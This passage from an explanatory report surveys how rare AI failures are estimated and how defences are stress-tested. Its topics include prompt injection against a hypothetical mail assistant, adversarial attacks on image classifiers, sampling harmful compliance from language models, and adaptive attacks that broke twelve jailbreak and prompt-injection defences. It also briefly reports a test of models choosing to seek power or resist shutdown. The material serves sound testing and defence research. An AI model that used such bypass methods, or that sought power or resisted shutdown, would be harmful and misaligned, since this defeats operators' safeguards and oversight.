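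Real attackers fall between these cases, and they also learn from their failures. In the LLMail-Inject contest, about 1.4 percent of the distinct messages succeeded. If every message had been equally likely to succeed, a contestant would have had an even chance of at least one success after about 48 messages. A skilled contestant probably needed fewer, while others could have sent many more without success.

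### An example in which the ranking reverses

Two hypothetical policies could each run the mail assistant, which handles a million ordinary messages a day. Policy A fails on 1 in 1,000 messages, and no search finds a message that makes it fail more often. Policy B fails on 1 in 1,000,000, but it always fails when a message contains a certain rare phrase.

If nobody is looking for the phrase, A fails 1,000 times a day and B fails once. The operator's test would also favor B. On 3,000 archived messages, she would expect about three failures from A and have a 99.7 percent chance of seeing none from B.

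Then an attacker finds the phrase and adds 10,000 messages a day that contain it. A fails on about 10 of them, so its daily failures rise to about 1,010. B fails on all of them, so its daily failures rise from 1 to 10,001. The two policies fail equally often, 1,001 times a day each, when the attacker sends 1,000 messages a day, and B is worse if the attacker sends more.

Counting failures may even understate the risk from B. The attacker decides when B fails and can choose the customer, so each failure could do more harm than one of A's random mistakes. An attacker targeting a particular customer needs one message to make B fail and about 700 to have a 50% chance of making A fail, so A isn't safe from a patient attacker either.

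The risk measures differ on these policies in the same way. The table gives the probability of failure per message, for ordinary mail in every row except the last.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 99.9 percent quantile | 0.001 | 0 |
| Mean over the worst 0.1 percent of messages | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mean over the worst 0.01 percent of messages | 0.001 | 0.01 |
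| Maximum over all messages anyone could send | 0.001 | 1 |

B looks a thousand times better on average loss but a thousand times worse on maximum loss. The quantile doesn't reflect B's weakness. The mean beyond the quantile does, but B would look worse only if the operator knew the loss on the worst 1 in 10,000 messages, which a test on 3,000 messages can't measure.

B's one advantage is that it fails about once a day in ordinary use, so an operator who investigates each failure could discover the phrase before an attacker does. If she blocked it and no other phrase triggered failures, B would be the much better policy, but she would rarely know whether other such phrases existed.

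### What robustness has cost in ordinary accuracy

In the example, the policy with the better worst case makes a thousand times as many everyday mistakes. Making real models more robust has nearly always increased their everyday mistakes too, but by much less. The best records are for image classifiers, which researchers have compared for years on a public leaderboard called RobustBench. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, describes the standard test as a collection of white-box and black-box attacks. The organisers also invite attacks tailored to particular models, because a defence can overfit to the standard test.

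The leaderboard's busiest table uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. In April 2026, the table showed that an ordinarily trained model labelled 94.78 percent of untouched images correctly and none of the attacked ones. A well-known defended model from 2018 scored 87.14 percent on untouched images and 44.04 percent on attacked ones. The top model, from 2024, scored 93.68 and 73.71 percent, after training with 300 million extra synthetic images. The second-place model scored higher than that under the standard attacks, at 75.28 percent, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10.

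The ordinary model on that list is a weak baseline, so the gap of about one percentage point understates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended models on four of the leaderboard's tables with ordinary models, the best of which scored 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10. The top defended model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on untouched images as that ordinary model.

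The next table gives Bunzel's averages. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and the last two show how many points the defended models lost on untouched images. The same-architecture comparison covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel had a figure for exactly the same network design.

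| Images and permitted change | Accuracy on untouched images | Robust accuracy | Points below same architecture | Points below best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total (Euclidean) change of 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

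The comparison with the same architecture is a fairer estimate of how much the defence itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also differ from the defended ones in size and design. It is still rough, because the ordinary scores come from published papers with different training recipes, and in two of the four rows only nine or ten models had an exact match. The figures are also averages over many years of work. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy of new defended models on untouched images rose from 62.6 percent in 2019 to 77.4 percent in 2024, the year of the newest model in the comparison.

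Whether the defended model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary images depends on what share of inputs come from attackers, as it did with policies A and B. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the top defended CIFAR-10 model is a better choice than the leaderboard's ordinary model once attacked images exceed about 1.5 percent of the total. The threshold is about 7 percent when the comparison is with the 99.5 percent model, assuming that attacks reduce its accuracy to zero too. The ordinary model is better for an application that attackers rarely target, unless the mistakes they can force are especially harmful.

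### Whether the trade-off is inherent

By 2018, several groups had noticed that robustness and accuracy seemed to conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that attackers could fool the more accurate ones with smaller changes. One suggested reason was that a model has to be sensitive to small details to tell similar dog breeds apart.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The model has to guess a label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature of the input matches the label 95 percent of the time. Many weak features each lean very slightly towards the label but are almost entirely noise. Their average gives the right label more than 99 percent of the time, so an accurate model will rely on them. The attacker can shift every feature by an amount too small to affect the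 strong feature but large enough to make all the weak features lean the other way.

They showed that any model with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy on this task. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The strong feature is wrong in 5 percent of cases. A model with 1 percent errors overall can get at most a fifth of these cases wrong, so when the strong and weak features disagree, it must side with the weak ones at least 80 percent of the time.
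2. In the 95 percent of cases where the strong feature is right, the attacker reverses the weak ones. The result looks exactly like a natural disagreement in which the weak features are right.
3. The model therefore sides with the weak features at least 80 percent of the time here too, and is wrong. It gets at most 20 percent of these cases right, and 20 percent of 95 percent is 19 percent.

A model that ignored the weak features would score 95 percent with or without an attacker. More data wouldn't remove the conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness, which comes from the task itself. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that training for robustness could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full datasets.

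In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real images aren't like this. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, defined as the largest difference at any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, while the usual attack can change each pixel by at most 0.031. The other three datasets they checked were also well separated, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

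When classes are this far apart, a model can in principle be both accurate and robust. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves a dog image by less than *r*, it is still within *r* of a dog and more than *r* from any image of another class, so the label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not inherent" and blamed current training methods. The robust networks they examined did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap for two of the methods they tested.

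Both proofs can be right, because the two classes in the artificial task overlap and so fail Yang and colleagues' condition. The disagreement is about whether classes of real images also overlap, and for these benchmarks the measurements support Yang and colleagues. But they acknowledge that they measured finite collections of images, while their theorem concerns every image that could occur. They also showed only that an accurate and robust classifier exists, not how to train it. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, writing that even where such a classifier exists, ordinary models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and will lose it when training stops them from using those features.

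Another problem with relying on distances between images is that a changed picture of a dog can stop looking like a dog while remaining far from every cat in the collection. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90 percent as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. A model that agreed with human judgement on those images would be marked wrong, so some of the remaining error comes from the choice of set.

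The leaderboard's history suggests that training methods caused much of the early loss of ordinary accuracy. Between the 2018 model and the 2024 leader, accuracy on untouched images rose by more than 6 points while robust accuracy rose by almost 30. If the 2018 model had already been at an unavoidable limit, gaining robustness should have lowered accuracy on untouched images. Progress has been slower on harder images. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader scores 75.22 percent on untouched images and 42.66 percent on attacked ones, while the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison scores 96.08 percent on untouched images. Nobody has trained a model that closes that gap, and the existence proof doesn't establish how much data or computation it would take.

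## Finding and estimating rare failures when nobody is attacking

A tester can establish a very low failure rate without most of the random trials it would otherwise take by searching for failures as an attacker would, then correcting for having searched. Unlike an attacker, she picks only situations that ordinary use could produce and accounts for how common each one is. The result is an average-case estimate of how often the policy fails in ordinary use.

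### Learning where an agent fails

Uesato and colleagues set out to predict which starting situations would make a trained agent fail, so that they could test it in those situations. It is hard to train a predictor on the agent's own past failures because a good agent rarely fails. Their typical simulated humanoid would fall only two or three times if it were run for as many episodes as it was trained on.

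Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, though, and the training records already contained those falls. The method uses them as follows:

1. For each training episode, the tester takes the starting situation, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions. She leaves out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often.
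2. She trains a small neural network to predict the chance of failure from the other three items.
3. She draws a batch of ordinary starting situations at random and uses the network to predict how likely the agent is to fail on each.
4. She runs the agent only on the situation with the highest prediction. If it doesn't fail, she draws a new batch and tries again.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on a car in a racing simulator as well as on the humanoid. For the car, the starting situation was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall was a failure. For the humanoid, the starting situation was a standing pose. They drew tracks in batches of 1,000 and poses in batches of 10,000.

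If the predictor were perfect, the quickest search would find the single worst situation and run the agent on it repeatedly. Drawing a new batch of situations each time gives some protection if the predictor is wrong about the one it ranks worst. The predictor can still guide the search when it is badly wrong about the overall failure rate. If it overstates every chance of failure a hundredfold, it ranks the situations in the same order, so the search picks the same ones.

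The table gives results for five agents of each type. The first three rows concern finding one failure, and their figures are medians. The last two rows concern estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided episodes to find a failure | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
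| Random episodes to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided episodes to estimate the rate | 750 | 15,000 |

The saving in time was smaller, because training the predictor also takes time. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to make the typical humanoid fall. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Overall, it was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car.

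Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the finished humanoid from every pose that had made it fall during training. Finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes. One of the five agents had learned to handle all of those poses but still had faults, so replaying them found nothing and the testers had to go back to random poses.

### From failures to a failure rate

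A search that makes the humanoid fall in 33 episodes shows that it can fall, but 1 in 33 is obviously not its failure rate. The standard correction is importance sampling, a statistical method in which the tester draws situations from a distribution of her own choosing and gives each result a weight that undoes the choice. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in ordinary use and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the tester picks it. If *c* is 1 when the policy fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate from *n* tests is:

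(1/*n*) × Σ *c*(*x*) × *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), summed over the *n* situations tested

A failure in a situation that she picks 50 times too often therefore counts for one fiftieth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure rate. She picks *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and counts each failure there as *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), so multiplying the two cancels *Q*(*x*) and leaves the ordinary probability *D*(*x*). This works for any *Q* that gives some chance to every situation in which the policy can fail.

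Suppose 1 in 1,000 messages reaching the mail assistant contains a long forwarded thread. The assistant fails on 1 in 100 of these threads and on 1 in 1,000,000 other messages, so its true failure rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. The operator can run 10,000 tests. If she picks messages at random, she has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures.

Suppose she instead uses forwarded threads for half of her 10,000 tests. She then picks threads 500 times as often as they occur, so each failure on a thread has a weight of 0.002. She picks other messages about half as often as they occur, so each failure on those has a weight of about 2. She can expect 50 failures among the 5,000 threads and will probably see none among the rest. Her estimate would be 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

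That is slightly too low, because it leaves out the failures on other messages. If she repeated the exercise many times, such a failure would turn up in about one of every 200 repetitions, and its large weight would raise that repetition's estimate to about 21 in 100,000. The many slightly low estimates and the few very high ones average out to the true rate. But she will probably do the exercise only once, and then she will probably get the low figure.

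Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when the tester picks each situation in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its chance of failure. In the example, this rule gives forwarded threads about 9 percent of the tests instead of half, and other messages get the rest because their rare, heavily weighted failures cause most of the error. To apply the rule, they drew ordinary situations at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. Drawing and discarding situations takes almost no computation compared with running the agent.

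Guided estimation needed 14 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. These savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate requires a fair sample of all the ways the agent fails.

They also used the estimates to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in its training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among those 36. The guided estimates picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. The last version was not always the best. Training had steadily reduced the average loss, but falls had become so rare that training no longer did much to prevent them.

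### The most likely way to fail

Aviation engineers have a related method called adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Uesato and colleagues controlled only the starting situation, but here a search algorithm also controls the random events along the way, such as a pilot's turns or sensor errors. The algorithm receives a reward if the run ends in a failure and a penalty at each step, which is larger for less probable events. Over many simulated runs, it learns to cause failures with events that are as ordinary as possible.

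Engineers used the method to find near misses in simulated encounters between aircraft using ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Others later applied it to simulated cars approaching pedestrians at a crossing. The penalty matters because a search without one tends to return absurd accidents, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the side of a car. An engineer can study a plausible sequence and decide what to change. But one sequence doesn't give a failure rate, since the policy may also fail in thousands of less probable ways that add up to a larger risk. The sequence is also only as plausible as the probabilities in the simulator.

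### Learning from tests that nothing fails

Testers of language models can learn even from queries that the model handles well. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses once may have an elicitation probability of zero or of 1 in 500, and a single answer can't show which.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how many failures a test misses when it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but it complied at least once with 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five,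 the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

A developer can measure elicitation probabilities on a small set of test queries and use them to predict what a much larger number of queries will bring. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked out how, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. The developer wants to know the highest elicitation probability that will turn up among, say, 100,000 queries, and has tested only 1,000. The method has three steps:

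1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

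The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the upper tail of this plot is a straight line. Jones and colleagues assumed that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern, based on an analogy to the way language models improve with longer training. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove the assumption, so the case for the method rests mainly on how well it forecasts.

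As a simplified example with only two points, suppose that the top 1 percent of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6, and the top 0.1 percent at least 10^-4. Making the share ten times smaller reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, each further factor of ten reduces it by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 10^-2.7, or 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^-1.8, or 1.7 percent. So a developer who has never seen the model misbehave should still expect one of 100,000 queries to make it do so in about one of every 60 answers.

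### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

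When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. In their detailed results, the figure for the highest elicitation probability is 72 percent. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all of the scores and extrapolates from it, so its forecasts depend mostly on typical queries. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

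| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one answer gives the target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by a factor of thousands. More test queries helped the extreme-value method but made little difference to the baseline.

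The direction of an error matters as much as its size for safety, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the extreme-value method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

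These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be computed directly from the model's word probabilities. But a real user would accept any wording of the same content. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled many answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a later query did. The forecast correctly predicted that a later query would exceed one half in 75 percent of these cases.

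Another experiment, which involved no misuse, used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model to set it up as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to several questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended work.

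The mail assistant's operator could use the same method. She would replay each of 1,000 archived messages several hundred times and record how often the assistant sent or deleted something it shouldn't have. She would then use the ten worst messages to make a forecast for the next million. This takes several hundred thousand runs, though she could stop early on messages that look harmless, since the forecast uses only the ten worst.

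### Cheaper estimates of an elicitation probability

The method's main practical drawback is the number of runs it needs, which importance sampling can reduce. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model gives it, divided by the probability that the altered model gives it. Anyone who can run both models can calculate both probabilities exactly. Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

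It does need examples of the unwanted behaviour to build the altered model, and for a rare enough failure nobody has any. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a copy of the model towards the event, using a score for how close an answer comes to it. The copy may learn one easy route to the event and neglect the others. The estimate is then too low if no sample takes a neglected route, and a sample that does take one gets a huge weight, like the failure on an ordinary message in the mail example. The procedure therefore monitors how uneven the weights are, and keeps the copy closer to the original when they become unstable.

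They tested more than 300 events with probabilities down to 1 in a billion. For the events they could check best, which were rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the copy is included. On the smaller of their two models, 128 samples per estimate were typically enough to get 95 percent of estimates within a factor of about 16. That is a wide margin, but plain sampling with 128 samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

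Those events were artificial, such as particular words or word fragments appearing in the output, because the researchers needed to know the right answer. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A failure that matters, such as an agent deleting a customer's records after forty steps of work, is harder to score and much harder to check.

### Estimating a failure that nobody can find

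All of these estimates depend on producing at least a few failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a tester could estimate the probability of failure without producing any. They illustrate why this might be possible with a model that outputs a hash of its input. A tester can estimate the probability of a particular hash by treating the hash function's output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces that hash.

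Wu and Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a tiny language model choose a given token (a word or piece of a word). The models had one to four layers and always chose their most probable next token, so all of the randomness came from the input. The given tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs, but each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

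They tried two types of method. One, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produced the token. The other recorded the model's internal activity just before the output on each of the 65,536 runs, without searching for such inputs, and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then joined first parts to second parts from different runs, as though the two were independent, which gave about four billion artificial records. The estimate was the share of these that would have produced the token.

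Both types of method beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better than the method that joined records. Wu and Hilton still consider the latter promising because it might work where searching is hopeless. They acknowledge that their setting was artificial, since the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and a developer worried about one output token could just block it.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) went back to the same models and tokens and found a problem with the comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because their error measure is undefined at zero. In practice, a tester doesn't have the true probabilities, since she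 is trying to estimate them.

Parulekar and Liu proposed an error measure that can handle zeros, and their own method based on splitting. Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If 1 in 10 cases gets past a first threshold, 1 in 10 of those gets past a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the probability of getting past all nine is 1 in a billion, but each step needs only a modest sample. They applied splitting to the model's internal activity, with thresholds based on how close the target token was to being ranked first by the model.

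The best method depended on how heavily each type of error was penalized. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Wu and Hilton's method of joining records tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, while the more accurate one is more useful to an operator choosing which of a hundred possible faults to fix first.

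### Where the estimates stop holding

Uesato and colleagues' method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the ways its predecessors did. If training removes all the old faults and introduces a new one, the predictor will direct tests to the wrong places, and the operator may get no warning. Suppose the mail assistant fails on ordinary messages ten times as often as in the earlier example. The true rate would then be about 2 in 100,000, but in 19 repetitions out of 20 the operator would see only failures on forwarded threads and report about 1 in 100,000, with weights that looked stable and an estimate that looked precise.

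Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with faults too rare for random testing to find. They also point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the chance of failure, so the guided test is less likely to leave out a situation completely.

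A change in ordinary use can make any of these estimates wrong. If the operator signs up a law firm and forwarded threads rise from 1 in 1,000 messages to 1 in 10, the assistant's failure rate rises about ninetyfold. She can correct for this without new tests by reweighting the failure rates she already has for threads and other messages to match the new mix. She can't do this for a type of message she has never tested.

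Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a query could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar queries. They predicted unseen queries better by applying extreme value theory to a whole set of estimates. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and suggested that developers keep updating their forecasts from live traffic.

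Wu and Hilton suggest a way to prepare for inputs that nobody can sample in advance. The tester would define a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that might occur, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under it. Each input would have a tiny probability, so the tester would need accurate estimates of probabilities far smaller than any method has yet estimated accurately.

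An attacker doesn't draw messages from any distribution the operator has on record. If he learns about the forwarded threads, he will send nothing else, and the failure rate on his mail will be 1 in 100 instead of 1.1 in 100,000. The rate will then rise as he discovers which threads work best. The operator can't correct for this by reweighting her results, because the weights depend on how often each message occurs, which he decides after seeing what the assistant does. Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts have the same limit. They apply to people who keep drawing queries from one fixed source, and the experiments did not include anyone who read the model's refusals and adjusted the next query.

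## Adaptive attacks, and what a failed attack proves

An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against a particular defence. For example, an attacker might watch how the mail assistant handles one message before writing the next. Many published tests instead use a static test set, a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. Defences that do well on static sets have usually failed against adaptive attacks, and a defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one.

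### Lower and upper bounds

Nobody can try every message a stranger might send, but a tester can sometimes limit the worst-case risk from both sides:

*L*(*x*₀) ≤ max *L*(*x*) ≤ *U*, with the maximum over all *x* in *S*

Here *x*₀ is an input in *S* that an attack has found. *U* comes from a certificate, a proof that no input in *S* has a loss above *U*.

If a tester finds a message that makes the assistant delete files half the time, the worst-case failure probability is at least one half, whatever other tests showed. It may be higher, because another message may cause deletions more often. If she finds no bad message, she has no upper bound on that probability and knows only that this search, with this much effort, didn't find one.

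A message that succeeds once may work every time or only rarely, so a single success doesn't show how high the lower bound is. The tester can find out by sending the message many more times. She should count only the new runs, because she chose the message for its first success.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

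A failed attack is still some evidence that a filter is secure, and that evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find any weakness that existed. Suppose that 9 in 10 new filters have a serious weakness. If a search detects 95 percent of weak filters, a filter that survives it has about a 31 percent chance of being weak. If the search detects only 10 percent of them, the chance is 89 percent, barely below the original 90 percent. Nobody knows these detection rates for a real search, but researchers have several times gone back to defences that survived their first tests and attacked them harder.

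### A certificate for pictures

The best-known certificate for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. It turns an ordinary classifier into a more stable one as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each, with standard deviation σ at every pixel.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on all the copies and return the most common label.
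3. Let *p* be the share of noisy copies that get this label, and calculate the radius *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve.

Changing the picture by a total (Euclidean) distance of less than *R* cannot alter the answer. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 97.7 percent, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2 and the radius *R* is 0.5, the same limit as in one of the RobustBench tables.

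The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change much. A shift of size *d* can reduce the winning share from *p* to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.25 leaves at least 84 percent of the vote, and a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 50 percent, at which point another label could tie. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented.

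A certificate has drawbacks. Each answer takes many runs of the classifier, the classifier has to cope with noisy pictures, and the tester has to estimate *p* from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The certificate also doesn't cover changes beyond the radius. A survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), mentions a "Shadow Attack" on certified classifiers. It makes smooth changes of colour and shade that people hardly notice, and the classifier may then certify the wrong label. This doesn't refute any proof, because the changes exceed the certified radius.

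### Why text has no comparable certificate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why this approach doesn't carry over to language models. An attacker who alters a picture starts from an original with a correct label, and a small change should leave that label correct, so the pictures close to the original are a natural set to certify.

A jailbreak has no such original. The developer wants the model never to explain how to build a bomb, however the user asks. Likewise, a stranger who writes to the mail assistant can write the whole message himself instead of changing a few words in an honest one, so the set contains every text that fits into the model's input. Smoothing might show that changing a few words in one message makes no difference, but two successful attacks may have no words in common.

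A proof also needs an exact definition of failure, and nobody has one for "harmful" text. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of building defences for language models on the kind of foundations that certified image classifiers have. Even for images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, finds no defence that has provable guarantees, is robust in practice and works at large scale.

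The mail assistant's operator can get something like a certificate for the software around the model. If FIDES labels text correctly, its guarantee holds for every possible message, but it covers only the actions the software controls.

### Image defences that failed a second test

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, whose designers claimed without formal proof that they resisted white-box attackers. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, which stops the usual search but doesn't remove the inputs that fool the classifier.

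Some of these defences cleaned up the picture before classifying it, using a step that had no usable gradient. The researchers ran this step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged, which was nearly true. Other defences altered each picture at random, which made the gradient from a single run misleading, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many runs. They broke six defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits set in each defence's own paper. The attacks reduced the accuracy of the six, without any additional protection, to between 0 and 9 percent.

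They also listed signs that an attack failed because the attack was poor. If the attacker may change a picture without limit and still sometimes fails, something is wrong with the search, because he could substitute a different picture. Other signs are that random guessing finds bad inputs the gradient search missed, or that a black-box attacker does better than a white-box one. The mail assistant's operator could run a similar check by switching her filter off. If her testers can't break the assistant without the filter, their failure to break it with the filter on isn't evidence that the filter works.

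*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that almost no developers of new defences tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They broke all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of a model without the defence.

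Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In other cases, the testers' search maximised a quantity that could be high even when the classifier gave the right answer, so a perfect search would still have failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

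All thirteen defences failed, but the researchers chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. They reported every defence they had chosen, whatever the result. They also allowed that some of the ideas might improve robustness if somebody could support them with a stronger test.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The last column of the table gives the success rates of their own attacks.

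| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences and adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds markers or reminders so that the model keeps to its task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95 percent; RPO, 98 percent |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100 percent; Meta SecAlign, 96 percent |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90 percent or more; PIGuard, 71 percent |
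| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case; MELON, 95 percent |

For most of the prompt-injection defences they used a search that works like selective breeding:

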